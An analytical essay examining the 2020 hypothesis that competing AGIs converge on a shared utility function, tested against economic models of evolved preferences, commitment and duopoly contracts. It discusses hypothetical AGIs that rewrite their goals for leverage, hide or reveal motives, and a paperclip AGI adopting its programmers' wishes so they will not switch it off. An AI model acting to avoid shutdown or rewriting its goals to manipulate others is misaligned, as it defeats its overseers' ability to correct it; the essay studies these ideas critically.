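# Whether competition makes agents converge on the same utility function

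## The claim and the terms it uses

If competition for survival is strong enough, agents might all end up with almost the same utility function, or ranking of outcomes from worse to better. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) proposes this hypothesis for artificial general intelligences (AGIs), machines that could handle as wide a range of problems as people can. According to the paper, the survivors' shared ranking makes other agents treat its holder well. For example, it might make the holder keep its promises or refuse to pay blackmailers.

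Miller and colleagues write in their abstract that AGIs in highly competitive environments "might converge" on the same utility function, and they stress in the body of the paper that this might not happen. They use "hyper-competitive" to describe an environment with many equally equipped AGIs that do not coordinate, where falling slightly behind the others means death.

Economists had by then spent some decades on a related question about people. If material success determines who leaves descendants or imitators, does a population end up full of people who care only about their own material success, or do other motives last? Alger and Weibull (2018) survey the answers in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*. This literature is a good place to test the hypothesis because it has theorems where the 2020 paper has mostly stories and small examples. The literature and the paper both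 rely on a few terms that are easy to confuse.

### What an agent wants and what keeps it going

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Someone who would rather walk to work than cycle, and rather cycle than drive, could give the three options 3, 2 and 1. The numbers 30, 12 and 5 would work equally well, because only the order matters unless chance is involved, in which case the relative sizes of the gaps matter too. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, points out that economists use the function to describe someone who picks what she prefers, and don't mean that she literally maximises it. For Miller and colleagues, the function has to actually exist inside the agent, because their AGI can rewrite it and then show others the new version, perhaps by opening its code to them.

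A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it values as a means to something else. When a person takes the bus to visit a friend, the visit is the final goal and the bus ride is an instrumental one. If the friend moves in next door, the person no longer has a reason to take the bus. Miller and colleagues use "utility function" to mean an AGI's final goals.

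An agent's material payoff is whatever determines its survival or spread, regardless of what the agent wants. For a bakery, it is profit. If the baker cares more about good bread than about profit, her utility rises with the quality of the loaf and she may buy expensive flour, but the shop stays open only if the profit covers the rent. A baker who cared only about profit would be *Homo economicus*, the type whose utility equals its own material payoff.

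Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, in *From Teleology to Evolution*, use a trust game to quantify the gap between utility and material success. One person, call him the lender, decides whether to trust another with his money. If he keeps it, he earns *s*, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the borrower earns nothing. If he lends it and she repays him, he earns 1 and she earns *r*, also between 0 and 1. If she runs off with it, he earns 0 and she earns 1, but her utility is 1 − *m*, where *m* represents her bad conscience. The modellers set *m* to zero when they calculate material success.

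She repays whenever *m* is greater than 1 − *r*. If *r* is 0.6, she repays when *m* is above 0.4, and she gives up 0.4 in material payoff each time someone trusts her. She can still do better than a borrower without scruples, because she gets 0.6 from a loan and an untrusted borrower gets nothing, but only if her conscience gets her loans that the other borrower would not get.

### Equilibrium and stability

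Alger's main example has two people fishing in one lake. Each chooses how much effort to put in. A person who chooses effort *x* when the other chooses *y* earns a material payoff of (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*². The first term is the catch, which shrinks as the other person fishes harder, and *x*² is subtracted for the person's own effort.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Suppose both fishers care only about their own material payoff. If one puts in an effort of 4, the other's payoff from an effort of *x* is 8*x* − *x*², which also peaks at 4, so (4, 4) is an equilibrium and each earns 16. They would each earn nearly 16.7 if both cut their effort to about 3.3, but then either could gain by fishing harder.

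A type is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common in a population, it earns more material payoff than any rare newcomer. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973 for fixed behaviour, so it would apply to fishers who were each born to one level of effort and could not change it. If nearly all of them fish at an effort of 4, they earn 16 each, while a newcomer born to 3 or 5 earns 15. Newcomers at every other level also earn less than 16, so an effort of 4 is evolutionarily stable.

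### Letting preferences evolve

People choose their level of effort based on their situation and what they want, rather than being born with it. The more interesting question is therefore which wants would spread. Several economists had touched on this question before anyone had a method for answering it.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who hopes to get it for $16,000. Nobody believes him if he just says he will go no higher. So he makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. At any higher price the house now costs him over $21,000. The seller can see this and, unless he refuses out of spite, sells at $16,000. The buyer gains by making one of his own options worse, provided the seller knows about it.

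Gary Becker suggested in 1976 that selection for genetic fitness may largely explain the preferences that economists take as given, including self-interest and altruism toward kin (quoted in Collins, *Becker on evolution and economics*). *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) combined this idea with Schelling's idea of commitment. In Frank's paper, people commit themselves through their tastes, as Schelling's buyer does through a contract. For example, blushing exposes and embarrasses a liar, but being known to blush is an advantage in deals that require trust.

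In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned this into a method in which preferences drive behaviour, behaviour earns material payoff, and payoff determines which preferences spread. They applied it to a simple two-player game in which the players knew each other's preferences, and found that reciprocity was evolutionarily stable. Güth and Kliemt (1998) named the method in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*. The method is indirect because a preference can affect its holder's success only through the behaviour it leads to.

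Güth and Peleg (2001), in *When will payoff maximization survive?*, describe the procedure in two steps. The modeller first solves the game for every possible pairing of preference types, with each player maximising its own utility. The modeller then uses the material payoffs from those solutions, rather than the utilities, to look for an evolutionarily stable type.

Alger's lake example illustrates the steps. Suppose a spiteful fisher, whose utility is her own payoff minus half of the other person's, joins a population of fishers who care only about their own payoff. Suppose also that fishers can see each other's type. When she meets an ordinary fisher, the equilibrium efforts are about 4.52 for her and 3.87 for him. She fishes harder because it hurts him, and he fishes less because effort yields less on a busier lake. Her material payoff is about 16.02, while ordinary fishers earn 16 among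 themselves. While spiteful fishers are rare, almost everyone they meet is ordinary, so they do slightly better than the rest and become more common.

The margin is tiny, but it is enough to show that a population of pure payoff-maximisers is not stable here. Economists describe gains of this sort as a commitment effect: an agent does better because others see its preferences and change what they do. She does not earn more by wanting payoff more. (Two spiteful fishers who meet each earn only about 14.8, so spite is no blessing to the lake as a whole.)

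The method relies on some strong assumptions. Its first step assumes that players reach an equilibrium whatever the mix of types, which makes sense only if people adjust their behaviour much faster than preferences spread. Güth and Peleg concede that psychologically more convincing ideas about how people solve games would be better than full rationality. Alger and Weibull note that economists seldom model fitness itself and instead use material payoff as a proxy.

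### Two routes, and three things that might converge

Agents could come to share a utility function by selection or by self-modification. Under selection, types of agent that earn little material payoff die out, even if no individual ever changes. For example, bakers who love expensive flour go bankrupt, and profit-minded bakers take over their shops. Under self-modification, an agent deliberately changes its own utility function and judges the change by its current one. For example, a baker who loves good bread might take a pill that would make her love profit, because she expects to bake more good bread if her shop survives under her profit-loving self than if it closes.

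Berninghaus and colleagues modelled the trust game with both self-modification and selection. In one version, players choose their own conscience before the game, anticipating what it will bring them; in the other, consciences evolve. The basic results were similar, but Berninghaus and colleagues insist that the underlying laws are fundamentally different, which is a reason for caution in applying results from one version to the other. Selection needs a variety of types and enough time for poor performers to disappear, but as Güth and Peleg say, nobody has to be aware of it. Self-modification needs an agent that can edit its own goals and foresee how others will react.

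An agent's current goals also limit how it will modify itself, but they don't limit selection. The baker will refuse a pill that she expects to lead to worse bread, even if it would keep the shop open for a century. Under selection, a competitor would replace her. Miller and colleagues rely on both self-modification and selection, since their AGIs rewrite their own goals and an AGI that passes up a useful rewrite soon dies.

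However convergence happens, it can apply to agents' *behaviour*, their *instrumental goals* or their *final goals*. Three bakers on one street may keep the same hours and charge the same prices, so their behaviour has converged. They may also share instrumental goals, such as low rents and reliable ovens. Yet one may bake for the sake of the bread, another to put her children through university and the third for the money. Their final goals converge only if they all come to want the same thing for its own sake, as the 2020 hypothesis predicts AGIs will.

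Behaviour is the easiest of these to observe, but it is poor evidence about the others. In the trust game, every conscience above 1 − *r* leads to the same repayment, so a borrower just above that threshold behaves exactly like one with a much stronger conscience. Alger and Weibull give an example from bargaining experiments, where a fair offer may come from someone who cares about fairness or from a selfish person who expects the other side to reject anything less. On the lake, fishers born to an effort of 4 behave just like fishers who work out what will maximise their own payoff.

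One of the paper's referees pressed this point. The AGIs, the referee writes in the reports that the journal *Philosophies* published with the paper, seem to converge in behaviour and not necessarily in utility function. The paper opens with a story about an AGI that wants only paperclips and takes on its programmers' wishes so that they will not switch it off. The referee asks why those wishes should become a final goal when they could stay an instrumental one. The revised version did not fully answer this for the referee, who nevertheless thought the question not too relevant to the central argument. It seems more relevant than that, because an agent that treats others well only as a means will stop once doing so no longer serves its goals.

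"The same utility function" can mean two things. Economists usually write utility as a function of one's own choice and the other person's, so two fishers who each want a good catch for themselves count as the same type, even though they want the fish in different boats. In the second sense, agents share a utility function if they agree about how the world should go, as two agents that both want more paperclips in the universe do. Two agents that each want to survive are alike only in the first sense, and they may be deadly rivals. Miller and colleagues write that convergence on a goal like paperclips would make cooperation easier, while convergence on individual survival would make it harder.

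### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The 2020 paper takes its title from the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012. The thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent agent could have more or less any final goal, including one that people find pointless. Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions. The *weak* thesis is that for more or less any pairing of an intelligence level with a final goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. The *strong* thesis is that more or less any such pairing is possible in every environment.

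According to the convergence hypothesis, nearly all AGIs that last in a hyper-competitive environment have the same utility function. If this is true, the strong thesis fails in that environment. The weak thesis still holds, because it requires only that a goal fit some environments, and an AGI without rivals could still want nothing but paperclips. Similarly, a café owner with a private income can run her café purely to play the records she likes, but she can't do so for long on a street with thin margins and high rents.

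The 2020 preprint was titled *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, without the word "strong". Another referee worried that people would cite the paper as a reason not to fear AGI. The authors changed the title to include "strong" and added a sentence to the abstract saying that nothing in their analysis weakens arguments about the risks.

The instrumental convergence thesis, which goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008, holds that some instrumental goals, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, are useful for so many final goals that we can expect most intelligent agents to pursue them. Someone could accept this and still reject the convergence hypothesis, since the thesis places no limit on how much agents' final goals differ.

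How much the thesis predicts is open to dispute. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes it precise by asking whether an agent whose utility function is drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, would more likely than not pursue a given goal. He finds at least some truth in the thesis when the goal is power. But without knowing an agent's final goals, we often can't tell which of its options gives it more power, and then the thesis does little to predict what the agent will do. He argues that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. No agent in a hyper-competitive environment has that chance, though all of them would presumably still pursue survival.

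Keeping one's final goals intact is usually listed as a convergent instrumental goal, which is hard to reconcile with the 2020 hypothesis. An AGI that wants paperclips will normally not switch to wanting thumbtacks, because switching would lead to fewer paperclips. Miller and colleagues accept this as the normal case and present their scenarios as exceptions. They say that one could count these scenarios against goal preservation just as well as against strong orthogonality. They chose orthogonality because, in most of their examples, whether an AGI changes its final goal depends on how intelligent it is.

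## The argument from agents that rewrite their own goals

The idea that an AI system might gain by changing its own goals is older than the 2020 paper. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected most systems to protect their utility functions but allowed for some exceptions. In one, which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, credits to Carl Shulman, an agent that wants to deter an attacker adds a desire for revenge to its utility function, even for revenge that would do it more harm than good. It then shows the attacker the change, which gives the attacker reason to believe that the agent would retaliate.

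Omohundro called this an odd case, and in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) he still thought such situations rare, but he gave more familiar examples. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system might agree to a change that keeps some of its goals if the alternative is destruction. These systems are all in trouble, and the 2020 paper is in effect about what happens when every agent is in trouble all the time.

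### When a rewrite pays

An AGI judges whether to rewrite its goals by its current utility function. Miller and colleagues think it will usually expect to gain from a rewrite only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. An AGI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would therefore probably keep its goals.

One referee of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* found the idea of such a gain contradictory. The referee argued that if some other behaviour would lead to more paperclips, a paperclip maximiser could behave that way and still want paperclips. The authors answer that sometimes the useful behaviour is the rewriting itself. In their example, a villain with a gun and a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it changes its utility function. In the reports published with the paper, the referee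 accepts the example but doubts that it generalises.

That doubt seems fair, because agents can often influence each other without changing what they ultimately want. The essay *Agents synchronization* describes a hypothetical AGI that wants huge pyramids on the moon and competes for uranium with one that wants paperclips. The pyramid builder starts to care about metal because it can trade metal for uranium or threaten to withhold the metal, but its final goal is still pyramids. Rewriting a final goal makes a further difference only if the other agent considers the motive behind the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

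Miller and colleagues suggest several ways in which others could see the motive. AGIs might show each other their code, or submit it to a program that reveals their utility functions and nothing else. Their choices would also reveal much of what they want. The referee objected that an AGI could rewrite its utility function again right after showing it. Miller and colleagues reply that others could partly predict such changes, since an AGI would make them to influence others.

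Another referee raised updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that it would have chosen in advance. Such an agent can keep a promise even when breaking it would serve its goals better at the time, because making and keeping the promise was the best policy. It need not value honesty for its own sake. The referee points out that agents who understood this might adopt the decision theory instead of changing their goals. The paper sets the issue aside. If other agents could recognise an updateless agent, it could get many of the benefits described below while keeping its final goals.

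### Promises, bargains and blackmail

In the paper's simplest example, an AGI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Suppose the AGI gains 10 if she is nice and loses 3 if it gives her the reward. Once Alice has been nice, the AGI has no reason to give the reward, so it won't. Alice can predict this, so she is mean and the AGI gets nothing. If the AGI visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, Alice can trust it, and it gains 7 as measured by its original goal. The same change would also make its threats believable.

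Reputation can also make promises credible, but Miller and colleagues think it would work less well among agents that can rewrite themselves. An AGI that cheated a partner could win back trust by rewriting itself afterwards, so it would have less to lose by cheating. Refusing to rewrite itself would also look suspicious. They compare this to a spell that compels people to tell the truth. If everyone could cast it on themselves before a first date, people would distrust anyone who didn't. This matters for convergence because an AGI that would rather keep its goals comes under pressure to change them once its peers can change theirs.

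Bargaining is less likely to make agents converge. Two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An AGI that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. But this trait helps only against opponents that don't share it, because two such AGIs would both leave with nothing.

An AGI could protect itself from blackmail by publicly adopting a strong dislike of giving in, since blackmailers have little reason to threaten someone who won't pay. But it would first have to define blackmail. Miller and colleagues ask how a demand for $80 differs from a reasonable demand for $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. The AGI might still want to bribe some of its enemies.

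Some rewrites would make agents less alike. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet hostile agents, so it makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then produce green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a related trick in which Alice starts to care about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Ideally, Bob then threatens to make the sphere instead of threatening something terrible. Alice may still have to pay him, but nothing terrible happens if he carries out the threat. Another agent could pick a different sphere, and the two agents would then have different goals. One referee asked why such modifications should lead to a single utility function when they could just as well make agents' goals more varied.

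Being unable to lie can also leave an AGI worse off. Suppose an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AGI knows which. An attacker who knows the castle is strong goes away, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure raids the surrounding fields. If the AGI can lie, nobody believes its claims, so the attacker always raids. If it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence reveals a weak castle. If losing the castle counts as a loss of 10 and a raid as a loss of 2, the honest AGI loses 5 on average, while the one that can lie loses only 2.

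A reader proposed a remedy in response to *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, Häggström's (2020) blog post announcing the paper. The honest AGI could use a publicly visible random device that sometimes makes it stay silent about a strong castle. If it stays silent half the time when the castle is strong and always when the castle is weak, silence means a weak castle with probability two-thirds. If the attacker still only raids at those odds, the AGI loses 2 in three cases out of four, or 1.5 on average, a smaller loss than from lying. So the example counts against blunt honesty but doesn't show that an AGI needs to be able to lie.

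### From some influence to almost nothing else

The argument so far is that an AGI has reasons to change part of its utility function. The claim that AGIs will converge on the same utility function also depends on a hyper-competitive environment, in which many equally equipped AGIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive, and slightly weaker ones die. Miller and colleagues' fourth and last condition is that the AGIs do not coordinate to reduce the competition.

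One of the authors tells his game theory students a story to show where this leads. A city close to famine asks Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, for help. He destroys the remaining food and offers to free 70% of the people from the need to eat, choosing those who have mutilated themselves the most by the next day. According to the paper, nearly everyone then either accepts death or mutilates themselves almost to death, because if some survivors ended up much better off than dead, people who expected to starve would mutilate themselves more to take their places.

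For AGIs, the equivalent of mutilation is giving up what they care about. In the paper's model, each AGI plays a game with a random partner every day. The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which both gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. They can reliably agree to cooperate only by signalling it through their utility functions. Each AGI gives a share *p* of its utility function's weight to influencing others and the remaining 1 − *p* to its other goals. The paper assumes that resources increase with *p* and concludes that *p* will approach one if many AGIs are struggling to survive. It compares this to perfect competition between firms, which eliminates profits in the long run.

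The paper states this result without deriving it, but a small model that is not from the paper illustrates it. Each of 100 agents chooses a *p* between 0 and 1. The 70 with the highest *p* survive, with ties broken at random.

Suppose first that the sacrifice counts only for survivors. A survivor's original goal gets 1 − *p*, and a dead agent's gets nothing. If every agent chooses 0.5, each has a 70% chance of surviving, so the expected value for its original goal is 0.35. An agent that moves to 0.51 is sure to survive, which raises that value to 0.49. The others can do the same, and an agent gains in a similar way by going slightly higher when everyone is at 0.6 or 0.9. The increases continue, like the cuts in a price war between shops, until *p* reaches one and the original goals get nothing.

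Now suppose that survival is worth 1 and every agent gives up *p* whether it lives or dies. Economists call this an all-pay contest, and Voldemort's city is an example, since the people who starve have also injured themselves. The agents can't all settle on the same *p*. If they all chose 1, each would expect 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and an agent would do better to choose 0 and accept death. If they all chose 0, any agent could guarantee its survival by choosing a tiny *p*. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent picks *p* at random between 0 and 1, from a distribution under which an agent that picks *p* survives with probability *p*. Every choice therefore has an expected gain of *p* − *p* = 0.

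On average, about 64 agents choose a *p* above 0.9, about 24 choose one below 0.1, and only a dozen fall in between. The average *p* is about 0.96 among the survivors and about 0.09 among the dead. This is close to the paper's description of the city. Someone who met only the survivors would think that almost every agent had given up nearly everything.

So *p* ends up near one in both versions, at least among the survivors. But an AGI is supposed to rewrite itself because the change serves its current goal, and in both versions competition reduces the expected gain to zero. Self-modification can bring agents close to *p* = 1, but there they have no reason to prefer taking the last step to dying, so selection is needed to remove the ones that stop early.

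The result depends much more on the assumption that resources always increase with *p*. In the trust game of Berninghaus and colleagues, a borrower whose conscience is strong enough to make her repay gains nothing from a stronger one. If resources similarly stop increasing once *p* reaches some threshold, competition raises *p* only to that threshold.

Resources could also peak at an intermediate *p*, because carrying out promises and revenge uses up resources. Suppose that an agent's resources are 1.2*p* − *p*², where the first term is what it gains from others' trust and fear and the second is what it uses up by following through. They peak at *p* = 0.6, where the agent gets 0.36, while an agent with *p* = 1 gets only 0.2. If the 70 agents with the most resources survive, every agent will choose 0.6, and which of them die will be random. The agents have converged on *p*, but one can devote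 the remaining 0.4 to paperclips and another can devote it to thumbtacks. Competition has not made them give up nearly everything or given them the same final goals.

### What would influence be for?

Even if *p* did approach one, it isn't clear what the agent would then want, since influence is normally a means to something else. Miller and colleagues describe the shared utility function as optimised for survival, but a function can help its holder survive without assigning any value to survival. In fact, an agent that valued only its own survival would have the same problem the AGI first had with Alice, because it would break a promise whenever that was safer, and others would know it.

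An agent that valued only keeping its word and punishing blackmailers would be easier to trust. But it would want nothing in exchange for its promises, and if all agents were like this, they would have little to promise each other.

Perhaps the agent would value whatever its partners value. Game theorists call an outcome in which each player maximises the other's utility a Berge equilibrium. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) lists the requirements: the players have to know each other's utility functions well, each has to believe that the other is trying to help, and defection has to be detectable and damage the defector's reputation. The idea is also circular, because if each agent wants only what the other wants, neither has any particular goal.

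Some algebra (again an illustration) shows what happens just before that point. Let *a* be the number of paperclips and *b* the number of thumbtacks. A paperclip maximiser gives a weight of *p* to its partner's utility, so its own utility is *A* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pB*. Its partner, a thumbtack maximiser, does the same, so *B* = (1 − *p*)*b* + *pA*. Solving the two equations gives *A* = (*a* + *pb*)/(1 + *p*). With *p* at 0.9, the first agent's utility is about 0.53*a* + 0.47*b*, which still slightly favours paperclips. As *p* approaches one, both utilities approach the plain average of *a* and *b*. At exactly one, both equations reduce to *A* = *B*, which leaves the shared utility undetermined.

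On this reading, the agents end up with almost the same utility function, but the only goals they share are the ones they were supposed to have abandoned.

### Trading goals and refusing changes

One of the referees made a similar point, called "conservation of preferences". When one agent gives up some of its concern for paperclips in a trade, another agent takes some on. If a thousand AGIs with a thousand different goals all adopt the average, each gives paperclips a weight of only a thousandth, but the weights still add up to one across all the agents. The authors added a section about this to the published version and conceded that it "somewhat cuts against the spirit" of their conclusion.

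The referee did not expect preferences to be conserved exactly, because not every rewrite is a trade. An AGI that gives itself a taste for revenge, for example, doesn't make any other agent care about paperclips. But to the extent that agents do trade, the shared utility function depends on who took part, so the environment alone doesn't determine what survivors want. The referee concluded that if humanity builds a misaligned AGI, humanity loses its place in the bargaining, and the resulting function may give human welfare no weight.

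The same referee noticed that the argument might be self-defeating. The AGIs converge because they can't coordinate to limit competition, but agents with the same utility function should find it easier to coordinate. The preprint, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, did not discuss this. In the published version, Miller and colleagues accept that any convergence that helps AGIs cooperate violates their fourth condition and so makes further convergence less likely. The problem is less serious if the AGIs converge on each wanting its own survival.

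AGIs might also coordinate before they have converged, for example by agreeing on a maximum *p* well below one. Each would worry about the others cheating, but observable utility functions would help them check whether their neighbours had kept to the limit. The paper replies that a paperclip maximiser which had promised to keep at least half its weight on paperclips might break the promise in a way that only one neighbour could see, and so win that neighbour's favour. Still, the argument needs agents that can commit to almost anything except a limit on the competition that is ruining them all. According to the paper, we should be uncertain whether AGIs could escape this trap.

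They also describe why an AGI might refuse to change any further. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and each give equal weight to both goals. A third, powerful AGI then threatens war unless they learn to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. Agreeing could be worth it under their new utility functions, because peace would bring so many extra thumbtacks. If they agree, the former paperclip maximiser will have accepted two changes that each made sense at the time, and will hate the paperclips it was built to make.

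The AGI could have prevented this by adding a clause to its first rewrite that forbids any later change that would be worse for its original goal. For this reason, Miller and colleagues think a former paperclip maximiser would probably always give paperclips some weight. However, the clause makes the AGI harder to trust if partners fear that the old goal could erase the new ones. It also offers little protection in a hyper-competitive environment. A dead AGI makes no paperclips, so the clause would allow almost any sacrifice that kept the AGI alive and left paperclips some weight.

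The authors also allow that the best utility function might depend on the place or on what other agents want. Published replies are hard to find. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) and *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) list the paper or its preprint in their references. The most detailed published criticism seems to be in the referees' reports.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AIs that design their own successors, which bears on the claim that AGIs that pass up an advantage soon die. In this model, an AI's long-run success depends on how well its line of descendants keeps designing successful descendants, rather than on the AI's own fitness. Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise and can even fall towards zero. It does reach its highest attainable value if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has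 at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. Even then, two AIs with different final goals could be equally fit, so the result does not show that their goals would converge.

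## Models in which visible preferences change how rivals behave

Economists have modeled the gain that Miller and colleagues expect from a visible change of goals. These models let us calculate how large the gain is and how much of it remains once everyone has made the change. The lake with spiteful fishers was one such model, and the best-known one is about firms.

### Two firms and their managers

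In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) ask what a firm's owner should pay a manager to do. The owner wants profit, but the manager decides how much to produce. The owner can tie the manager's pay to profit, sales revenue or a mixture of the two, so that the manager maximises *w* × profit + (1 − *w*) × sales, where *w* can be any number, even a negative one. The owners of two competing firms choose their *w* at the same time, each manager learns the other's contract, and then the managers choose their output.

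Since profit is sales minus costs, the mixture equals sales minus *w* × costs. A manager whose *w* is below 1 therefore acts as if production cost less than it does.

Suppose the two firms sell the same product, each unit costs 2 to make, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 3.33 units, the price is 5.33, and each firm earns 11.1.

Now suppose the first owner changes the contract while the second keeps rewarding profit. For every extra unit the first firm makes, the second manager does best to make half a unit less. The first owner would therefore like an output of 5, because the rival then makes only 2.5. The price is 4.5, the first firm earns 12.5 and the second earns 6.25.

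A profit-maximising manager could not get the same result by announcing an output of 5, because the rival knows that if it responded with 2.5, the manager's most profitable output would be 3.75. The contract makes an output of 5 believable by setting *w* to −0.25, so that the manager behaves as if each unit brought in an extra 0.5 instead of costing 2.

The second owner can do the same. In this example an owner's best *w* is always minus a quarter of the rival's, so each owner's *w* is the best response to the other's only when both are 0. Both managers then ignore costs and maximise sales. Each firm makes 4 units, the price falls to 4, and each earns 8.

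| Weight on profit (first firm, second firm) | Output | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3.33 and 3.33 | 5.33 | 11.1 and 11.1 |
| −0.25 and 1 | 5 and 2.5 | 4.5 | 12.5 and 6.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 8 and 8 |
| 1 and 0 | 2.67 and 4.67 | 4.67 | 7.1 and 12.4 |

If one owner went back to rewarding only profit, that firm's earnings would drop from 8 to 7.1. So both owners keep contracts that leave their firms earning less than when they started, although customers get more of the product at a lower price.

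This is rather like what Miller and colleagues predict, in that both managers end up with the same objective, which exists to influence the rival and gives profit no weight of its own. But the weight is zero only because of the numbers chosen here. If the price were 8 minus total output, the equilibrium *w* would be 0.4, and if it were 22 minus total output, it would be −1. The owners also want profit throughout, and if the rival closed down, the remaining owner would go back to a *w* of 1. An AGI that rewrote its own goals would be both owner and manager, so it might have no part left that wanted to change them back.

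### Why a small change costs almost nothing

A firm can earn more profit by not maximising profit. To see how, we can split the new contract's effect on profit into two parts. The own-action effect is the change in profit that the firm's new output would cause if the rival did not react. The commitment effect is the further change caused by the rival's reaction.

Both firms start by making 3.33 units, and a new contract then leads the first manager to make 0.1 more. If the rival did not react, the first firm's profit would fall by 0.01. But the rival makes 0.05 less, which raises the price of everything the first firm sells and adds 0.17 to its profit. For one extra unit, the loss is 1 and the gain is 2.17. The gain exceeds the loss by the most at an output of 5, where the loss is 2.78 and the gain is 4.17. The loss grows with the square of the change, so it is small at first but eventually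 catches up with the gain.

The general argument needs a little calculus. Let π(*x*, *y*) be an agent's material payoff when it takes action *x* and the other agent takes action *y*. Let *t* measure how strongly the agent's utility departs from its material payoff, with *t* = 0 for *Homo economicus*. As *t* changes, the agent's material payoff changes at the rate

(∂π/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*t*) + (∂π/∂*y*)(d*y*/d*t*).

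The first term is the own-action effect and the second is the commitment effect. At *t* = 0, *Homo economicus* has already chosen the *x* that maximises π, so ∂π/∂*x* = 0 and the own-action effect is zero. If the commitment effect is not zero, a small move away from *t* = 0 in one direction raises the agent's material payoff. A newcomer with those slightly different preferences then earns more than the *Homo economicus* population around it, so that population is unstable.

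The commitment effect is zero if an agent isn't affected by what the other agent does, as with a fisher alone on a lake, or if the other agent doesn't react. Agents can't react to preferences they can't see, which is why models with hidden preferences give very different results.

A rival may also be unable to react. Fershtman and Judd point out that owners could order their managers to make 3.33 units. Without uncertainty, this would be another equilibrium, since neither owner could influence a rival manager with fixed orders. It would also be better for both firms. Richer contracts can support many other outcomes too. Fershtman and Judd think fixed orders are implausible in practice, because owners want managers to respond to changes in demand and costs that the owners don't see. Their case for managers who value sales therefore depends on uncertainty, but if the two firms' costs vary a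 lot and independently of each other, the equilibrium contracts move back towards profit.

### Complements and substitutes

On the lake and in the duopoly, when one agent does more, the other wants to do less. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. Actions are strategic complements if one agent doing more makes the other want to do more as well. Many of the effects of visible preferences depend on whether actions are substitutes or complements.

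Prices are often complements, meaning that when one firm raises its price, its rival gains customers and does best to raise its own price a little. Fershtman and Judd also consider two firms that sell similar but not identical products and choose prices instead of quantities. Each owner then wants a manager who is known to keep prices high, so both set *w* above 1, which penalises sales.

Suppose that the number of units each firm sells is 10 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and that a unit again costs 2. Profit-maximising managers would charge 4.67, and each firm would earn 14.2. The equilibrium *w* is about 1.18, which raises the price to 4.91 and each firm's profit to 14.8, so this time the firms gain and the customers lose. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found the same contrast: firms that compete in quantities behave more as they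 would under perfect competition, while firms that compete in prices behave more as if they were colluding.

Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, moved the idea from contracts to evolution. In their model, people meet in pairs and each earns a material payoff of (*b* − *x*)*x* + *cxy*, where *x* is one's own effort, *y* is the other person's, *b* is positive and *c* lies between −1 and 1. When *c* is positive, each person's effort helps the other and the efforts are complements, and when *c* is negative, effort harms the other and the efforts are substitutes. The lake example has *b* = 10 and *c* = −0.5.

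Each person maximises λ × own payoff + (1 − λ) × the other's payoff. λ is 1 for *Homo economicus*, lower for an altruist and higher for a spiteful person. The evolutionarily stable value is λ = 1 − *c*/2.

The derivation is short if we divide the utility by λ, so that it becomes own payoff plus *a* × the other's payoff, with *a* = (1 − λ)/λ. A person with weight *a* chooses *x* so that *b* − 2*x* + *cy* + *acy* = 0. The first three terms are ∂π/∂*x*, so ∂π/∂*x* = −*acy*. If the other person has the same *a*, they change their effort by *c*(1 + *a*)/2 for each unit of change in *x*, and each unit of their effort is worth *cx*. At the stable value, the own-action effect and the commitment effect cancel:

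−*acy* + *cx* · *c*(1 + *a*)/2 = 0.

Since *x* = *y* when everyone is alike, this gives *a* = *c*/(2 − *c*), which is the same as λ = 1 − *c*/2. (Alger and Weibull print the weight as *c*/2 in their survey, but that doesn't fit the value of λ they give.)

Bester and Güth restricted λ to between ½ and 1, which rules out spite, so they reported that pure self-interest was stable whenever *c* was negative. As Alger and Weibull recount, Bolle and Possajennikov each pointed this out in 2000, and Possajennikov worked out the spiteful case.

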